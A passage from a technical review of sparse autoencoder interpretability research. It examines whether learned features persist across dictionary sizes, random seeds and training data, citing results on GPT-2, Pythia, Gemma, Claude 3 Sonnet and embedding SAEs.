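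One recurring feature represents O-type stars, which are hot and very bright. It appeared in all three main SAEs, which increase in both size and $k$, with cosines above 0.98. Each SAE had exactly one feature in this direction, so the feature showed no sign of splitting.

A feature for periodicity in astronomical data also appeared in all three SAEs, but the largest added narrower ones, including one for quasi-periodic oscillations in blazars (galaxies with a jet pointing towards Earth). O'Neill and colleagues present this as a standard case of feature splitting, although the broad feature remained alongside the narrower ones, as in the larger SAEs that Peng and colleagues describe. Because "splitting" can mean either this pattern or the replacement of a broad feature by narrower ones, researchers can disagree about how common it is even when they agree on the data.

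Some apparent splits were spurious. For "Luminous Blue Variables", a type of star, the nearest-neighbour method found three features in the largest SAE. One was the same feature, and the other two were for Lyman break galaxies and Lemaître-Tolman-Bondi models, which have little to do with such stars or with each other. O'Neill and colleagues suggest that the method grouped them because their abbreviations, LBV, LBG and LTB, look alike. Every feature in a larger SAE has a nearest feature in a smaller one, however distant, so tracing features back this way always produces something that looks like a family tree.

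To test whether these trees were consistent, the researchers traced features from the largest SAE to the smallest, both directly and through the middle one. If each feature split cleanly into its own set of narrower features, both routes would give the same sets. The sets matched perfectly for some features, mostly those with three or fewer descendants, but for the rest the overlap was only 0 to 0.6. Features that simply recur were therefore easy to follow across sizes, while those that seemed to split were often not.

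Peng and colleagues make their comparisons separately and don't check whether the counterparts of each persistent feature also match one another. They could do so without further training.

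## How features change with dictionary size inside language models

Most of what researchers know about dictionary size comes from token activations rather than embeddings. Studies of token activations usually examine what a larger dictionary gains over a smaller one, whereas Peng and colleagues examine which features of the smaller dictionary survive in the larger one. Many of the token-activation results seem to count against persistence, but they differ from Peng and colleagues' results partly because the studies address different questions.

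### SAE stitching

The most systematic of these comparisons uses SAE stitching, which moves features from one SAE into another. Leask and colleagues trained eight SAEs on the layer 8 activations of GPT-2 small, doubling the size each time from 768 to 98,304. They used 300 million tokens and the same L1 penalty for each SAE. From size 3,072 upwards, an input activates 42 to 44 features on average. Sparsity therefore hardly changes, whereas $k$ quadruples in the embedding SAEs. Leask and colleagues also applied stitching to the two Gemma Scope SAEs.

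For each pair of SAEs, the procedure has four steps:

1. Sort the large SAE's features into novel features (nothing similar in the small SAE) and reconstruction features, with a threshold of 0.7 for GPT-2 and 0.4 for Gemma.
2. Add the novel features to the small SAE. Their encoder weights stay the same, so they activate on the same inputs as before.
3. Swap each connected group of similar features, removing the small SAE's features and inserting the large SAE's reconstruction features.
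4. Measure the reconstruction error and the average number of active features as these changes accumulate.

*Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, an online post by Bussmann and Leask about the same project, gives the counts from the experiment behind the 0.7 threshold. In that experiment, they added each feature of the size-1,536 SAE to the size-768 SAE separately.

| Effect of adding the feature | Novel (cosine up to 0.7) | Reconstruction (above 0.7) |
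|---|---|---|
| Error falls | 628 | 281 |
| Error rises | 29 | 598 |
| Total | 657 | 879 |

The 657 novel features make up 43% of the larger SAE, although the post's introduction gives the share as about 35%. Adding all of them lowers the small SAE's error by almost 10%. Random variation between training runs is unlikely to explain most of them, because when Leask and colleagues compared SAEs of equal size, 94% of features had a counterpart with a similarity above 0.7.

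One novel feature responds to "make sure". Its nearest counterparts respond to words such as "suggest" (cosine 0.352), "surely" (0.301) and "protect" (0.299). The small SAE lacks this feature, and its squared error is 0.589 higher on inputs where the feature is active than on other inputs. The larger SAE's error is only 0.293 higher on those inputs. At the other extreme, the pair of features with a cosine of 0.99 activates on the word "with".

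The 879 reconstruction features outnumber the 768 features of the small SAE, so at least 111 of them share their nearest counterpart with another feature. Some of these are ordinary splits, and others seem to combine several features from the small SAE, as in "blue square". Such combinations are hard to count because, at a threshold of 0.7, most uneven mixtures match only one of their parts.

Swapping connected groups almost always lowers the number of active features. Most individual swaps also raise the error, but Leask and colleagues report that swaps made after adding the novel features lower it on average. A few large decreases in error could outweigh many small increases. The drop in active features is the clearer result, and it fits the idea that larger SAEs combine features to describe the same information more sparsely.

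### Does the supply of novel features run out?

If GPT-2 had a fixed set of features and the larger SAEs had found most of them, the share of novel features should fall as dictionaries grow. Bussmann and Leask tested this by building what they call Frankenstein's SAE. They started with the size-768 SAE and went through the larger ones in order, adding only features whose cosine similarity with every feature already collected was below 0.7. Their post gives the size of the collection at three points. The other numbers below are calculated, assuming that each collection draws on every SAE up to the size shown.

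| Largest SAE included | Features trained | Features kept | Share kept since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,536 | 2,304 | 1,425 | 43% |
| 12,288 | 23,808 | 10,485 | 42% |
| 49,152 | 97,536 | 40,214 | 40% |

The share of features unlike anything in the smaller SAEs barely falls as dictionary size grows. It is still about 40% at size 49,152, so none of the smaller SAEs was close to complete.

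A feature can differ from every individual feature in the smaller SAE without adding new information. For example, an equal mix of three perpendicular features from the smaller SAE has a cosine of only 0.58 with each, so it would count as novel. In the error test on the smallest pair of SAEs, 628 of the 657 novel features reduced the error, which suggests that most of them do add information. This isn't conclusive, because an L1 penalty makes activations too small, and even a redundant feature might make up for some of the shortfall.

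### Weekdays as an example of splitting

In the comments under their post, Bussmann and Leask describe a feature of the size-768 SAE that represents weekdays in general. The size-49,152 SAE has separate features for individual days, and the direction of the general feature seems to lie close to the average of the day-specific ones. Their plot also shows a few features that cover several days.

Whether the weekday feature has "survived" depends on how similar the directions for the seven days are. If every pair of days has cosine $\rho$, the average direction has a cosine with each day of

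$$\sqrt{\frac{1+6\rho}{7}}.$$

If the day features are perpendicular, the cosine similarity between "weekday" and each day is 0.38, and "weekday" has no match among them. If the cosine similarity $\rho$ between any two days is about 0.41, the similarity between "weekday" and each day rises to 0.7, and maximum matching could pair "weekday" with "Monday" and count the feature as persistent. Matching by activation would be less likely to match them. If the seven days are equally common, "Monday" is active in a seventh of the cases where "weekday" was, which gives a correlation of roughly $\sqrt{1/7}$, or 0.38.

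Bussmann and Leask don't say which days each multi-day feature covers. One of these features might still cover the whole week, so the example shows that narrower features appeared, but not that the broad one disappeared.

A reader of the post asked whether split features are separate alternatives or points in a shared space. Days of the week could be both, because they are mutually exclusive but may lie around a circle in a plane. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) examines this possibility, using "manifold" for a continuous shape such as a circle. Its toy example is an SAE trained on points from a circle. A larger SAE can reduce its loss by covering the circle with more directions, possibly instead of learning rarer features. In that case, the extra features divide one concept more finely rather than represent new concepts.

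Stitching would classify most divisions of a circle correctly. Four evenly spaced directions already put every point of the circle within 45 degrees of one of them, a cosine of 0.707, so any further direction would count as a reconstruction feature. Higher-dimensional shapes can fit many more directions that are over 45 degrees apart, so a larger SAE could keep adding "novel" features that all describe the same shape.

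### Rare concepts in Claude 3 Sonnet

In 2024, researchers at Anthropic compared much larger dictionaries trained on Claude 3 Sonnet, including ones with about 1 million and 34 million features. Leask and colleagues recount that a larger SAE had features for individual chemical elements that a smaller one did not represent. The Anthropic researchers also reported a systematic relationship between how common a concept is and how large a dictionary must be to have a feature for it, similar to what the recovery principle predicts.

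Other examples look more like splitting. In the largest SAE, the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge was close to features for other San Francisco landmarks, such as Alcatraz and the Presidio, while a smaller SAE had a broader San Francisco feature. Peng and colleagues interpret the landmark features as molecules that share an atom for the region. They suggest that the sparsity penalty was too high, and that an SAE that could use more features at once would represent the shared atom separately.

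The forum post *Comments on Anthropic’s Scaling Monosemanticity* lists features from the 1-million dictionary beside their counterparts in the 34-million one. A feature for making weapons or drugs corresponds to one for making drugs, which looks narrower. A feature for villainous plots to take over the world corresponds to one for expressions of a desire to seize power, which is arguably broader. A feature for people planning terrorist attacks corresponds to one for explosives and terrorist tactics. These differences are only weak evidence that features change meaning between sizes rather than persist, because two people could easily describe the same feature this differently.

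### How many features recur almost exactly

None of these examples gives the share of a small SAE's features that reappear in a larger one. Varadi, Marosi and Antal (2025) measured this share directly in *Circuits, Features, and Heuristics in Molecular Transformers*, though for a model of molecules instead of ordinary language. Their transformer has six layers and 25 million parameters, and writes chemical structures as strings of text. For each layer, they trained SAEs with 2,048, 4,096 and 8,192 features, using an L1 penalty. They found the nearest neighbour of each smaller SAE's features in a larger SAE, and counted a feature as recovered if its cosine similarity to that neighbour exceeded 0.9.

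| Layer | 2,048 to 4,096 | 4,096 to 8,192 | 2,048 to 8,192 | Mean cosine, 2,048 to 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 46.3% | 22.7% | 46.6% | 0.625 |
| 1 | 79.3% | 82.0% | 71.8% | 0.923 |
| 2 | 68.0% | 74.2% | 49.2% | 0.880 |
| 3 | 58.0% | 65.2% | 38.4% | 0.857 |
| 4 | 45.1% | 60.7% | 27.3% | 0.818 |
| 5 | 35.1% | 52.8% | 26.7% | 0.773 |

Over 80% of features recur in only one of the 18 comparisons, between the two larger SAEs at layer 1, though Varadi and colleagues emphasise this figure. In the last two layers, just over a quarter of features recur after a fourfold increase in dictionary size.

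The strict threshold accounts for some of the loss. At layer 5, the mean cosine of 0.773 implies that the unrecovered features still average about 0.7, so many of them would probably pass the 0.7 threshold that Peng and colleagues use. The recovery rate could therefore be 27% at 0.9 and above half at 0.7. At layer 0, by contrast, the mean cosine between the two larger SAEs is only 0.406, and the unrecovered features average about 0.25, not far above the 0.166 that Varadi and colleagues found for random directions. Many of those features may never have trained properly.

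These counts match each feature to its nearest neighbour, and several features can share the same neighbour, so fewer may have a partner of their own. For the smallest SAE at layer 1, between 51% and 72% of features recur in both larger SAEs, depending on how much the two sets of recovered features overlap. Of these figures, this range is the closest to the persistence test on embeddings, and it uses a considerably stricter threshold.

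### Comparisons on newer SAEs

More recent studies have mostly examined whether larger dictionaries contain better features, without matching individual features across sizes. Several are still relevant to persistence.

*Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) measures how reliably features activate on texts similar to those that already activate them. In Gemma Scope, average sensitivity is 0.92 to 0.94 for SAEs with about 65,000 features and 0.85 to 0.87 for those with about 1 million. The decline remains after controlling for how often features activate, so larger SAEs having more rare features doesn't fully explain it. Some features may activate on a narrower range of texts as dictionaries grow, even if their directions stay the same.

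In a series of TopK SAEs trained on GPT-2, rare features lose more sensitivity than common ones in larger dictionaries. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026) reports that when the dictionary grows from 3,072 to 12,288 features, sensitivity falls from 0.998 to 0.956 for common features and from 0.650 to 0.585 for rare ones. The stability of common features is expected under the recovery principle. But the common features may be reliable in both SAEs without being the same features, and these SAEs were trained on only 10 million tokens.

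The public Gemma Scope 2 collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 3 models includes sizes of about 16,000 and 262,000 features. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) uses both sizes on the 27-billion-parameter model to study how a text's script, wording, language and meaning affect which features are active. The results are nearly identical at the two sizes, but they are averages, which could stay the same even if every individual feature changed.

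These SAEs also have an unusual training objective. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) explains that it covers several nested dictionary sizes at once, and that the smaller dictionaries tend to hold coarse, widely used features while the larger ones add specific concepts. Because this objective encourages an SAE to keep its broad features, finding them at both sizes would be weak evidence that ordinary SAEs keep them too.

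The amount of training data complicates all of these comparisons. In *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data* (2026), doubling the dictionary size roughly doubles the number of distinct activations an SAE needs before its reconstruction stops improving. An SAE with about 128,000 features was still improving between 640 million and 1.28 billion training tokens, and repeating activations didn't make up for a lack of variety. Leask and colleagues trained all eight GPT-2 SAEs on the same 300 million tokens, so the largest may be the least fully trained. Some features without a counterpart in another SAE might have had one with more training data.

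The same concern applies to the embedding SAEs, which trained many times on the same set of about 90 million vectors. SAEs may need less varied data for embeddings than for token activations. If they don't, incomplete training could have made persistence look lower than it would with more texts.

### How most features can survive while most are new

Whether these results conflict with high persistence depends on the ratio of the dictionary sizes. Suppose the small dictionary has $m$ features, the large one has $M$, and a share $p$ of the small features have their own partners in the large one. Those partners make up $pm/M$ of the large dictionary. The share of novel features can therefore be as high as

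$$1 - \frac{pm}{M}$$

without contradicting a persistence of $p$.

| Size of the large dictionary relative to the small one | Highest novel share if all small features persist | Highest novel share if 70% persist |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 50% | 65% |
| 4 times | 75% | 82.5% |
| 32 times | 96.9% | 97.8% |

The size-1,536 GPT-2 SAE is twice the size of the smaller one, and 43% of its features are novel. Because this is below 50%, every feature in the smaller SAE could have survived. But few may have, since many of the 879 reconstruction features could resemble the same few features in the smaller SAE. The 657 novel features are strong evidence that the smaller SAE is incomplete, but their number barely constrains how many of its features persist.

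In the embedding results, the 2,974 persistent features of the size-4,096 Gemini SAE correspond to 36% of the features in the next larger SAE, but only 2.3% of those in the largest. Someone browsing the largest SAE at random would rarely come across them.

### Where the evidence does conflict

The clearest conflicting evidence comes from the deeper layers of the molecular transformer, because Varadi and colleagues started from the small dictionary, which is the right direction for testing persistence. At layers 3 to 5, most of the smallest SAE's features have no near-exact counterpart in an SAE four times as large. Many may have approximate counterparts, but that is a weaker claim than saying the features reappear essentially unchanged.

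Leask and colleagues also tested how well a single feature could identify known properties, such as the sentiment of an Amazon review or the language of a text. The effect of SAE size varied between datasets with no consistent pattern. If larger SAEs kept every useful broad feature and only added new ones, the best single feature should do at least about as well at every larger size. Noise in choosing the feature might explain some of the variation, but so might feature splitting, or absorption, in which a broad feature loses some of its cases to narrower ones.

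Theory gives a further reason to expect splitting in SAEs with an L1 penalty. Suppose an input activates two perpendicular features with strengths 3 and 4, for a total penalty of 7. A single feature pointing towards their sum would need a strength of only 5 to produce the same vector. With enough directions available, replacing a combination with a dedicated feature therefore always lowers the penalty. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) uses this argument to show that splitting can continue until every data point has its own feature. Points that lie in the same direction from the offset can share a feature, so splitting may stop earlier. On artificial data arranged in a cross, the best dictionary needs only four features, one for each arm.

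This describes the best possible dictionary when size is unlimited, and it conflicts with the idea that a sufficiently large SAE settles on a fixed set of atoms. But an SAE with 98,304 features trained on 300 million tokens is far from having one feature per data point, so a broad feature could still persist across all the sizes that researchers have tried.

The argument also applies less directly to TopK SAEs, whose training does not penalize the strength of activations. Replacing two active features with one helps a TopK SAE only if it can use the freed slot for another feature, which matters most when $k$ is too small for the input. The GPT-2 SAEs of Leask and colleagues and the molecular SAEs both used an L1 penalty, whereas the embedding SAEs used TopK. Their different results may therefore come from the training method as much as from any difference between token activations and embeddings.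 Peng and colleagues suggest testing their predictions on token activations, and doing so with both kinds of SAE would help separate the two explanations.

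## Whether matches survive a new random seed or new training data

A feature from a small SAE may have no match in a larger one because the two SAEs started from different random weights, rather than because they differ in size. Even two SAEs of the same size, trained on the same data, can learn different features if their seeds differ. Any comparison across sizes also involves different starting weights, so to judge how much size matters, researchers need to know how many features would match if only the seed changed.

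Suppose 70% of a small SAE's features have a match in an SAE twice as large. If a retrained SAE of the original size matches 95% of them, the change in size probably accounts for most of the unmatched features. If it also matches only 70%, there is no sign that size matters. The larger SAE can also match more features than the retrained small one, because it has room for features that a second small SAE happened to leave out.

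### How many features two seeds share

Paulo and Belrose compared two Pythia SAEs trained with different random seeds on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. The SAEs shared only 42% of their features when both encoder and decoder vectors had to match. With nine seeds instead of two, the share of features found in only one SAE fell from 58% to about 35%. A curve that levels off above zero fitted this decline better than one that keeps falling towards zero, so some features may stay unique to one run however many runs there are.

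For SAEs with about 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B, a much larger language model, the shared portion was 30%. These dictionaries were also four times as large, so the language model may not explain the difference. Among SAEs trained on Pythia, a larger share of features matched across seeds when the dictionary was smaller, $k$ was smaller, or training was longer. Paulo and Belrose doubt that absorption is the main cause of disagreement between seeds, because a smaller $k$ and longer training both increase absorption but also make the seeds agree more.

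These figures are far below the 94% that Leask and colleagues found for GPT-2. Their SAEs were smaller, used an L1 penalty, and only had to match in decoder direction. Paulo and Belrose also found that SAEs with an L1 penalty agree more across seeds than TopK SAEs, even at the same sparsity. Peng and colleagues' embedding SAEs use TopK, so seed dependence is a serious concern there.

Unshared features are often interpretable. Paulo and Belrose scored each feature's label by how well it predicted which texts activate the feature. Labels for features shared across more seeds scored higher on average, but many labels for features found in only one SAE also scored well. One such feature responds to abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations. Its label scored 0.865, although the feature's cosine similarity with its assigned partner in the other SAE was only about 0.10.

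Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a useful decomposition of a model's activations, not a complete list of the features the model uses. The result also fits a more optimistic account, in which the model has many more real features than either SAE has directions, and each SAE finds a different selection of the rarer ones. As expected under this account, the most frequently active features in their data tended to be shared by all nine SAEs, and the least active tended not to be shared. But many unshared features were active more often than shared ones.

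### Unstable features in a reproducible subspace

Finding out whether the same features go missing each time requires comparing more than two SAEs. Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features and $k=64$. For each feature in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 had a direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. On average, a feature had a match in about 75% of the other SAEs, but most features had matches in either nearly all of them or almost none. In one set of results, 52% of features were "stable", meaning that they recurred in at least 95% of the other runs, and 10% were "unstable", meaning that they recurred in at most 5%. In another set of results for the same layer and size, the figures were 45% and 8%.

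Stable features matter more to the reconstruction. Deleting unstable features barely changed the reconstruction or GPT-2's predictions, even when Gerasimov and colleagues deleted four times as many to make up for how rarely they activate. Among features with reasonably accurate labels, unstable features are also more likely than stable ones to have labels containing the word "substring" (39% versus 11%), such as 'the substring "wr" at the start of words', and less likely to have labels containing "phrase" (4% versus 32%).

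The study's title, *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, contrasts individual directions with the space they span together. Suppose two SAEs each have three perpendicular directions in the same three-dimensional space. Each direction in the second SAE could have cosines of 0.67, 0.67 and −0.33, in some order, with the three in the first. No pair would reach 0.7, so none of the features would match, even though both sets span the same space.

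Something similar seems to happen in GPT-2, whose activations have 768 dimensions. In equal-sized samples, unstable features effectively fill about 450 to 500 of these dimensions, whereas stable features fill about 620. A subspace fitted to the unstable features of one SAE captures those of another SAE almost as well as its own. The subspace is therefore reproducible, but it does not narrow down the individual features very much, because a random subspace of 450 dimensions would capture nearly 60% of a typical vector's squared length.

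Gerasimov and colleagues also tested the explanation on artificial data with 100 known features in 32 dimensions, 20 of them confined to a single plane. SAEs with different seeds recovered the other 80 almost perfectly, but the 20 in the plane recurred in only about a quarter of runs. The SAEs still agreed on the plane itself more than expected by chance. This shows that crowding features into a few dimensions can make them unstable, though Gerasimov and colleagues don't claim it explains every unstable feature in a real model.

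The features in the plane also fall outside the theory of Peng and colleagues, because any three directions in a plane are linearly dependent, which the isometry property rules out for any $k$ of 2 or more. If embeddings contain regions like this, SAEs could repeatedly find the same region but learn different atoms within it each time.

Larger dictionaries are not always less stable. These are the portions of stable features in TopK SAEs trained on several models.

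| Model and layer | 16,384 features | 32,768 features | 65,536 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 7 | 44.7% | 44.0% | 43.2% |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 18 | 68.1% | 62.9% | 50.9% |
| Pythia 160M, layer 4 | 42.1% | 55.8% | 63.4% |
| Pythia 160M, layer 7 | 51.3% | 56.9% | 31.6% |

The decline that Paulo and Belrose report therefore isn't a general rule. The type of SAE has a larger and more consistent effect. On GPT-2, 81% of features were stable in an SAE trained with an L1 penalty, compared with 52% in a TopK SAE of similar sparsity. The L1 SAE explained less of the variance in the activations, 83% compared with 89%. More training made the TopK SAEs more stable only up to a point, and about 8% of their features were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

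### Crowded features recur more often

Training dozens of SAEs takes a lot of compute, so Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, tried to predict from a single SAE which features would recur. They trained SAEs with three seeds at each of several values of $k$ on a 70-million-parameter Pythia model, with 8,192 features per SAE. A feature was stable if it had a match in both of the other seeds and unstable if it had a match in neither. At $k=64$, about 64% of features were stable. At $k=256$, only 3.4% were, partly because most features never activated. Even among the features that did activate, about 16% were stable.

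The best single predictor of whether a feature is stable was neighbour crowding, the average cosine between the feature's direction and those of its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. Crowding had an AUC of 0.816, compared with 0.610 for activation frequency. A classifier that combined these two with four other statistics reached 0.869. It worked nearly as well on larger Pythia models but less well on GPT-2.

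Lim and colleagues had expected isolated directions to match across seeds more often than directions in crowded regions. They thought every SAE would have to learn an isolated direction, but could arrange the directions in a crowded region differently. To explain the opposite result, they suggest that crowded regions may represent important concepts to which every SAE devotes many features.

Crowding could also produce matches by accident, since a region full of directions is likely to contain one within the threshold. To check this, Lim and colleagues compared the activations of matched features. The median correlation was 0.90, while the second-closest direction in the other SAE had a correlation of at most 0.03. Agreement was highest in the most crowded regions. When they also required matches to have correlated activations, the classifier's accuracy hardly changed. Most of these matches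 therefore seem to pair the same feature in both SAEs.

Features that recur across seeds and cluster together are not necessarily atoms, because composites that share a component also form clusters. If every seed learns "blue square" and "blue circle", those features will be both stable and clustered.

This study used the same data in the same order for every seed, as did those of Paulo and Belrose and of Gerasimov and colleagues. Lim and colleagues suspect that this makes features easier to match. The results may therefore overstate how much two entirely independent training runs would agree.

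### A single score for consistency

*Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) argues that researchers should report agreement between seeds whenever they report reconstruction error and sparsity. People share SAEs, reuse their labels across projects, and steer models by changing individual features. If a feature appears with only one seed, results that depend on it may not be reproducible.

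Their measure is the pairwise dictionary mean correlation coefficient (PW-MCC). Despite the name, it uses cosine similarities between directions and not correlations between activations. For two dictionaries of size $m$, with directions $a_i$ and $a'_j$ of length one, it is

$$\text{PW-MCC} = \frac{1}{m}\max_{\sigma}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\big|\langle a_i, a'_{\sigma(i)}\rangle\big|,$$

where the maximum is over one-to-one pairings $\sigma$, and Hungarian assignment finds the best one. Identical dictionaries score 1, and a direction that points exactly the opposite way counts as a perfect match.

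Song and colleagues report a PW-MCC of about 0.80 for TopK SAEs trained on language model activations, and present this as evidence that high consistency is achievable. This score isn't directly comparable to the findings that SAEs share 30% or 42% of their features, because it is an average cosine rather than a share of features. If every pair has a cosine of 0.8, all of them pass a threshold of 0.7, but the score is also 0.80 if two thirds of the pairs are identical and the rest have a cosine of 0.4. A score of 0.80 guarantees only that more than a third of the pairs pass. In the Pythia SAEs of Lim and colleagues, the average cosine with the nearest counterpart was 0.79, while about 64% of features at $k=64$ were stable. Some of the disagreement about whether SAEs are consistent may come from the choice of measure.

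Song and colleagues also tested the measure on artificial data with 16 true features. When the SAEs had the correct size and $k$, the directions learned by TopK SAEs had an average cosine similarity of 0.97 with the true directions, compared with 0.63 for SAEs with an L1 penalty. The ranking was reversed on GPT-2, where L1 SAEs were more stable. TopK's advantage in the simulation may depend on having the correct $k$, which nobody knows for a real model.

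Two further simulations used the wrong dictionary size.

| Features in the SAE | True features | Average cosine with true features | PW-MCC between seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160 | 80 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| 80 | 800 | 0.75 | 0.60 |

In the first row, the SAEs found nearly all the true features but still differed from each other, because each had 80 spare directions and used them differently. Low agreement between seeds therefore doesn't always mean the SAEs have missed the atoms.

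The second row is closer to the situation that Peng and colleagues assume, with far more atoms than directions. Persistence was high in their simulations, but some atoms in those simulations were much more common than others. Song and colleagues made all 800 features equally common. Each input has eight of them, so each feature appears in 1% of inputs, and the 720 that don't fit in the dictionary have a combined tail mass of 7.2. The recovery principle then doesn't guarantee that any feature will be recovered, because none is common compared with the tail. Since nothing favors one set of features over another, it makes sense that runs with different seeds would learn different sets.

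### A second seed for embedding SAEs

Peng and colleagues retrained three of their Gemini SAEs with new seeds. They compared each retrained SAE with the original of the same size and with the larger SAEs used to measure the original's persistence. All comparisons are by direction, with maximum matching at 0.7.

| Size | Matched by the second seed | Persistent, first seed | Persistent, second seed |
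|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 91.8% | 59.2% | 57.2% |
| 4,096 | 87.0% | 72.6% | 72.7% |
| 32,768 | 54.5% | 48.5% | 48.8% |

Persistence is almost the same for both seeds, so the rate of about 70% at size 4,096 wasn't a lucky result from one small SAE. However, both tests used the same larger SAEs, and Peng and colleagues did not repeat the test for Nemotron.

At size 512, the second seed matches 91.8% of features, but only 59.2% persist. Seed differences could explain some or all of this gap, because persistence requires a match in all eight larger SAEs, and each has its own random starting point. If each new seed independently removed 8.2% of features, about 50% would remain after eight comparisons ($0.918^8$). If the same features failed every time, 91.8% would remain.

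The same calculation gives a range of 50% to 87% for size 4,096 and 30% to 54.5% for size 32,768. Every measured persistence rate falls inside its range. A change of seed could therefore account for all the lost features or only some of them, depending on how often the same features fail. In the GPT-2 SAEs of Gerasimov and colleagues, failures are concentrated in certain features but not confined to them, so the true figure for embeddings probably lies between the two ends of each range.

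A fairer benchmark for size 512 would be to train eight more SAEs of that size and count a feature as persistent only if it has a match in all eight. SAEs of this size take the least compute to train. If about 60% of features persisted, retraining alone would explain the losses across sizes. A figure near 90% would show that changing the size, or $k$, removes many features.

The match rate between seeds falls steeply as dictionary size increases from 4,096 to 32,768, but size may not be the only reason. Peng and colleagues also doubled $k$ from 32 to 64, and Paulo and Belrose found that a larger $k$ reduces agreement. Both SAEs trained for the same number of steps, so the larger one also had less training per feature.

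### New training data

If features belong to the embedding model, they should also survive a change in the texts used to train the SAE. The recovery principle predicts that two SAEs will share the atoms that are common in both sets of texts. An atom for algebra might be common in one set but too rare in the other for the SAE to learn, so the two SAEs should agree only partially.

For each embedding model, Peng and colleagues trained SAEs of size 16,384, with $k=64$, on five mixtures of their data. One mixture was the full corpus. The other four came from two separate splits of the 12 datasets other than MIRACL, one by whether a dataset uses Wikipedia and one at random. Each half has six complete datasets, so even the random halves differ in the kinds of text they contain.

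Between 26% and 59% of directions match, depending on the pair of mixtures. When Peng and colleagues matched by activation instead, the range was 22% to 61%. Some pairs of mixtures overlap heavily, and the higher percentages may come from those pairs. For example, the Wikipedia mixture and one of the random halves share 31.3 million vectors, or 84% of that random half. Pairs with no datasets in common still share at least 26% of their directions, or more than 4,200 features.

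The new seed presumably accounts for some of the mismatch. Peng and colleagues have no second seed at size 16,384, but the rates at neighbouring sizes suggest that changing only the seed would leave between 54.5% and 87% of the features matched. The pairs that share 26% are well below that range, so the training data probably affect which features an SAE learns. For the pairs near 59%, the new seed might account for most of the mismatch.

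The matched features are mostly the ones the theory predicts. For pairs of mixtures that shared no datasets, Peng and colleagues measured each feature's prevalence in both mixtures and took the lower value. This value predicted, with an AUC between 0.839 and 0.927, whether the feature had a match. A feature that was common in one mixture but rare in the other was therefore less likely to match, which is hard to explain if the features SAEs learn are arbitrary.

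### The principal-component baseline

Two SAEs might agree because their training texts are alike, in which case any method would find similar directions in both sets of texts. Peng and colleagues tested this with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which the vectors vary most, then the direction of greatest variation perpendicular to it, and so on. They kept every component, giving 3,072 directions for Gemini and 4,096 for Nemotron. Because the sign of a component is arbitrary, they also counted components pointing in opposite directions as matches.

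At most 15% of the principal components matched across mixtures, and the median was 1%. PCA has no random seed, so only the data can have caused the differences. The SAEs matched better despite changes in both the data and the seed. Their matches therefore can't be explained by the mixtures being similar enough for every method to return the same directions.

However, PCA is an easy baseline to beat, because its match rate can be low even when two sets of vectors have very similar shapes. When several components account for nearly the same amount of variation, a small change in the data can rotate them into quite different directions within the same space. Each component must also be perpendicular to all the earlier ones, so a change in one affects those that follow.

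The centres of k-means clusters would be a harder baseline to beat. They don't have to be perpendicular, and like SAE directions they tend to lie where texts are concentrated. If they matched across mixtures as often as SAE features do, the SAE result would be better evidence of clusters of similar texts than of atoms. Peng and colleagues ran k-means on the full corpus for another experiment, but not on the separate mixtures.

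### Are seed-stable features the ones that persist?

None of the studies cited here tests whether the features that recur across seeds are also the ones that persist across dictionary sizes. Peng and colleagues report how many features pass each test but not how many pass both, though their counts put some limits on that number.

Features that recur with a new seed do not always persist across dictionary sizes. At size 512, 470 features have a match under the second seed but only 303 persist, so at least 167 features, about a third of the dictionary, recur with the new seed but have no match in at least one larger SAE. These may include composites that any small dictionary has to learn for lack of space. Some may also fail because persistence requires eight matches instead of one.

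The counts are weaker evidence on whether persistent features recur across seeds. At size 4,096, at least 2,442 of the 2,974 persistent features, or 82%, must have a match in the second seed. But if persistence and having a match were unrelated, about 87% would have one, so this minimum isn't evidence of a connection. At size 32,768, anywhere from 6% to 100% of the persistent features could have a match.

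Indirect evidence suggests that the two groups overlap more than they would by chance. Prevalence predicts both persistence across sizes and matching across datasets. In GPT-2, stable features activate on 0.44% of tokens on average, compared with 0.18% for unstable ones. Lim and colleagues found that frequency alone predicts stability only weakly, but that a feature's average activation strength predicts it much better, with an AUC of 0.780. Peng and colleagues' prevalence measure reflects both. Features that activate often and strongly may tend to pass both tests.

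Without training any more SAEs, Peng and colleagues could test whether the features of their original Gemini SAEs persist more often when they have a match in the second seed. At size 32,768, nearly half the features have no such match. If features with and without a match persisted equally often at that size, it would be difficult to argue that persistence identifies a fixed set of atoms that every good SAE finds.

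## Whether broad concepts disappear or return in larger dictionaries

Matching compares dictionaries with each other, so it can't show whether matched features represent a concept that people would recognise. Researchers can check this with labelled texts, such as words sorted by their first letter, by testing whether any feature in a dictionary picks out the texts with a given label. They can then follow a concept across dictionary sizes, even if a different feature represents it each time. Two research groups have done this with first letters. One found that broad features become less reliable as dictionaries grow, while the other found that the largest dictionaries recover broad concepts best.

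### Scoring a feature against a label

A feature becomes a yes-or-no test once a researcher chooses a threshold for its activation. Its recall is the share of the labelled texts that it selects, and its precision is the share of its selections that have the label. The F1 score combines the two:

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN},$$

where $TP$ counts the correct selections, $FP$ the wrong ones and $FN$ the labelled texts that the feature misses. Suppose 1,000 words begin with "s", and a feature selects 800 of them along with 100 other words. Its F1 is $1600/(1600+100+200)$, or 0.84.

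Peng and colleagues split the labelled texts into two halves. On the first half, they try every feature in the dictionary, using each of its positive activation values as a threshold, and keep the feature and threshold with the highest F1. They then score that pair on the second half. With up to 131,072 features and many thresholds for each, some pairs will fit the first half by chance, but that advantage shouldn't carry over to the second.

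### How narrow features absorb broad ones

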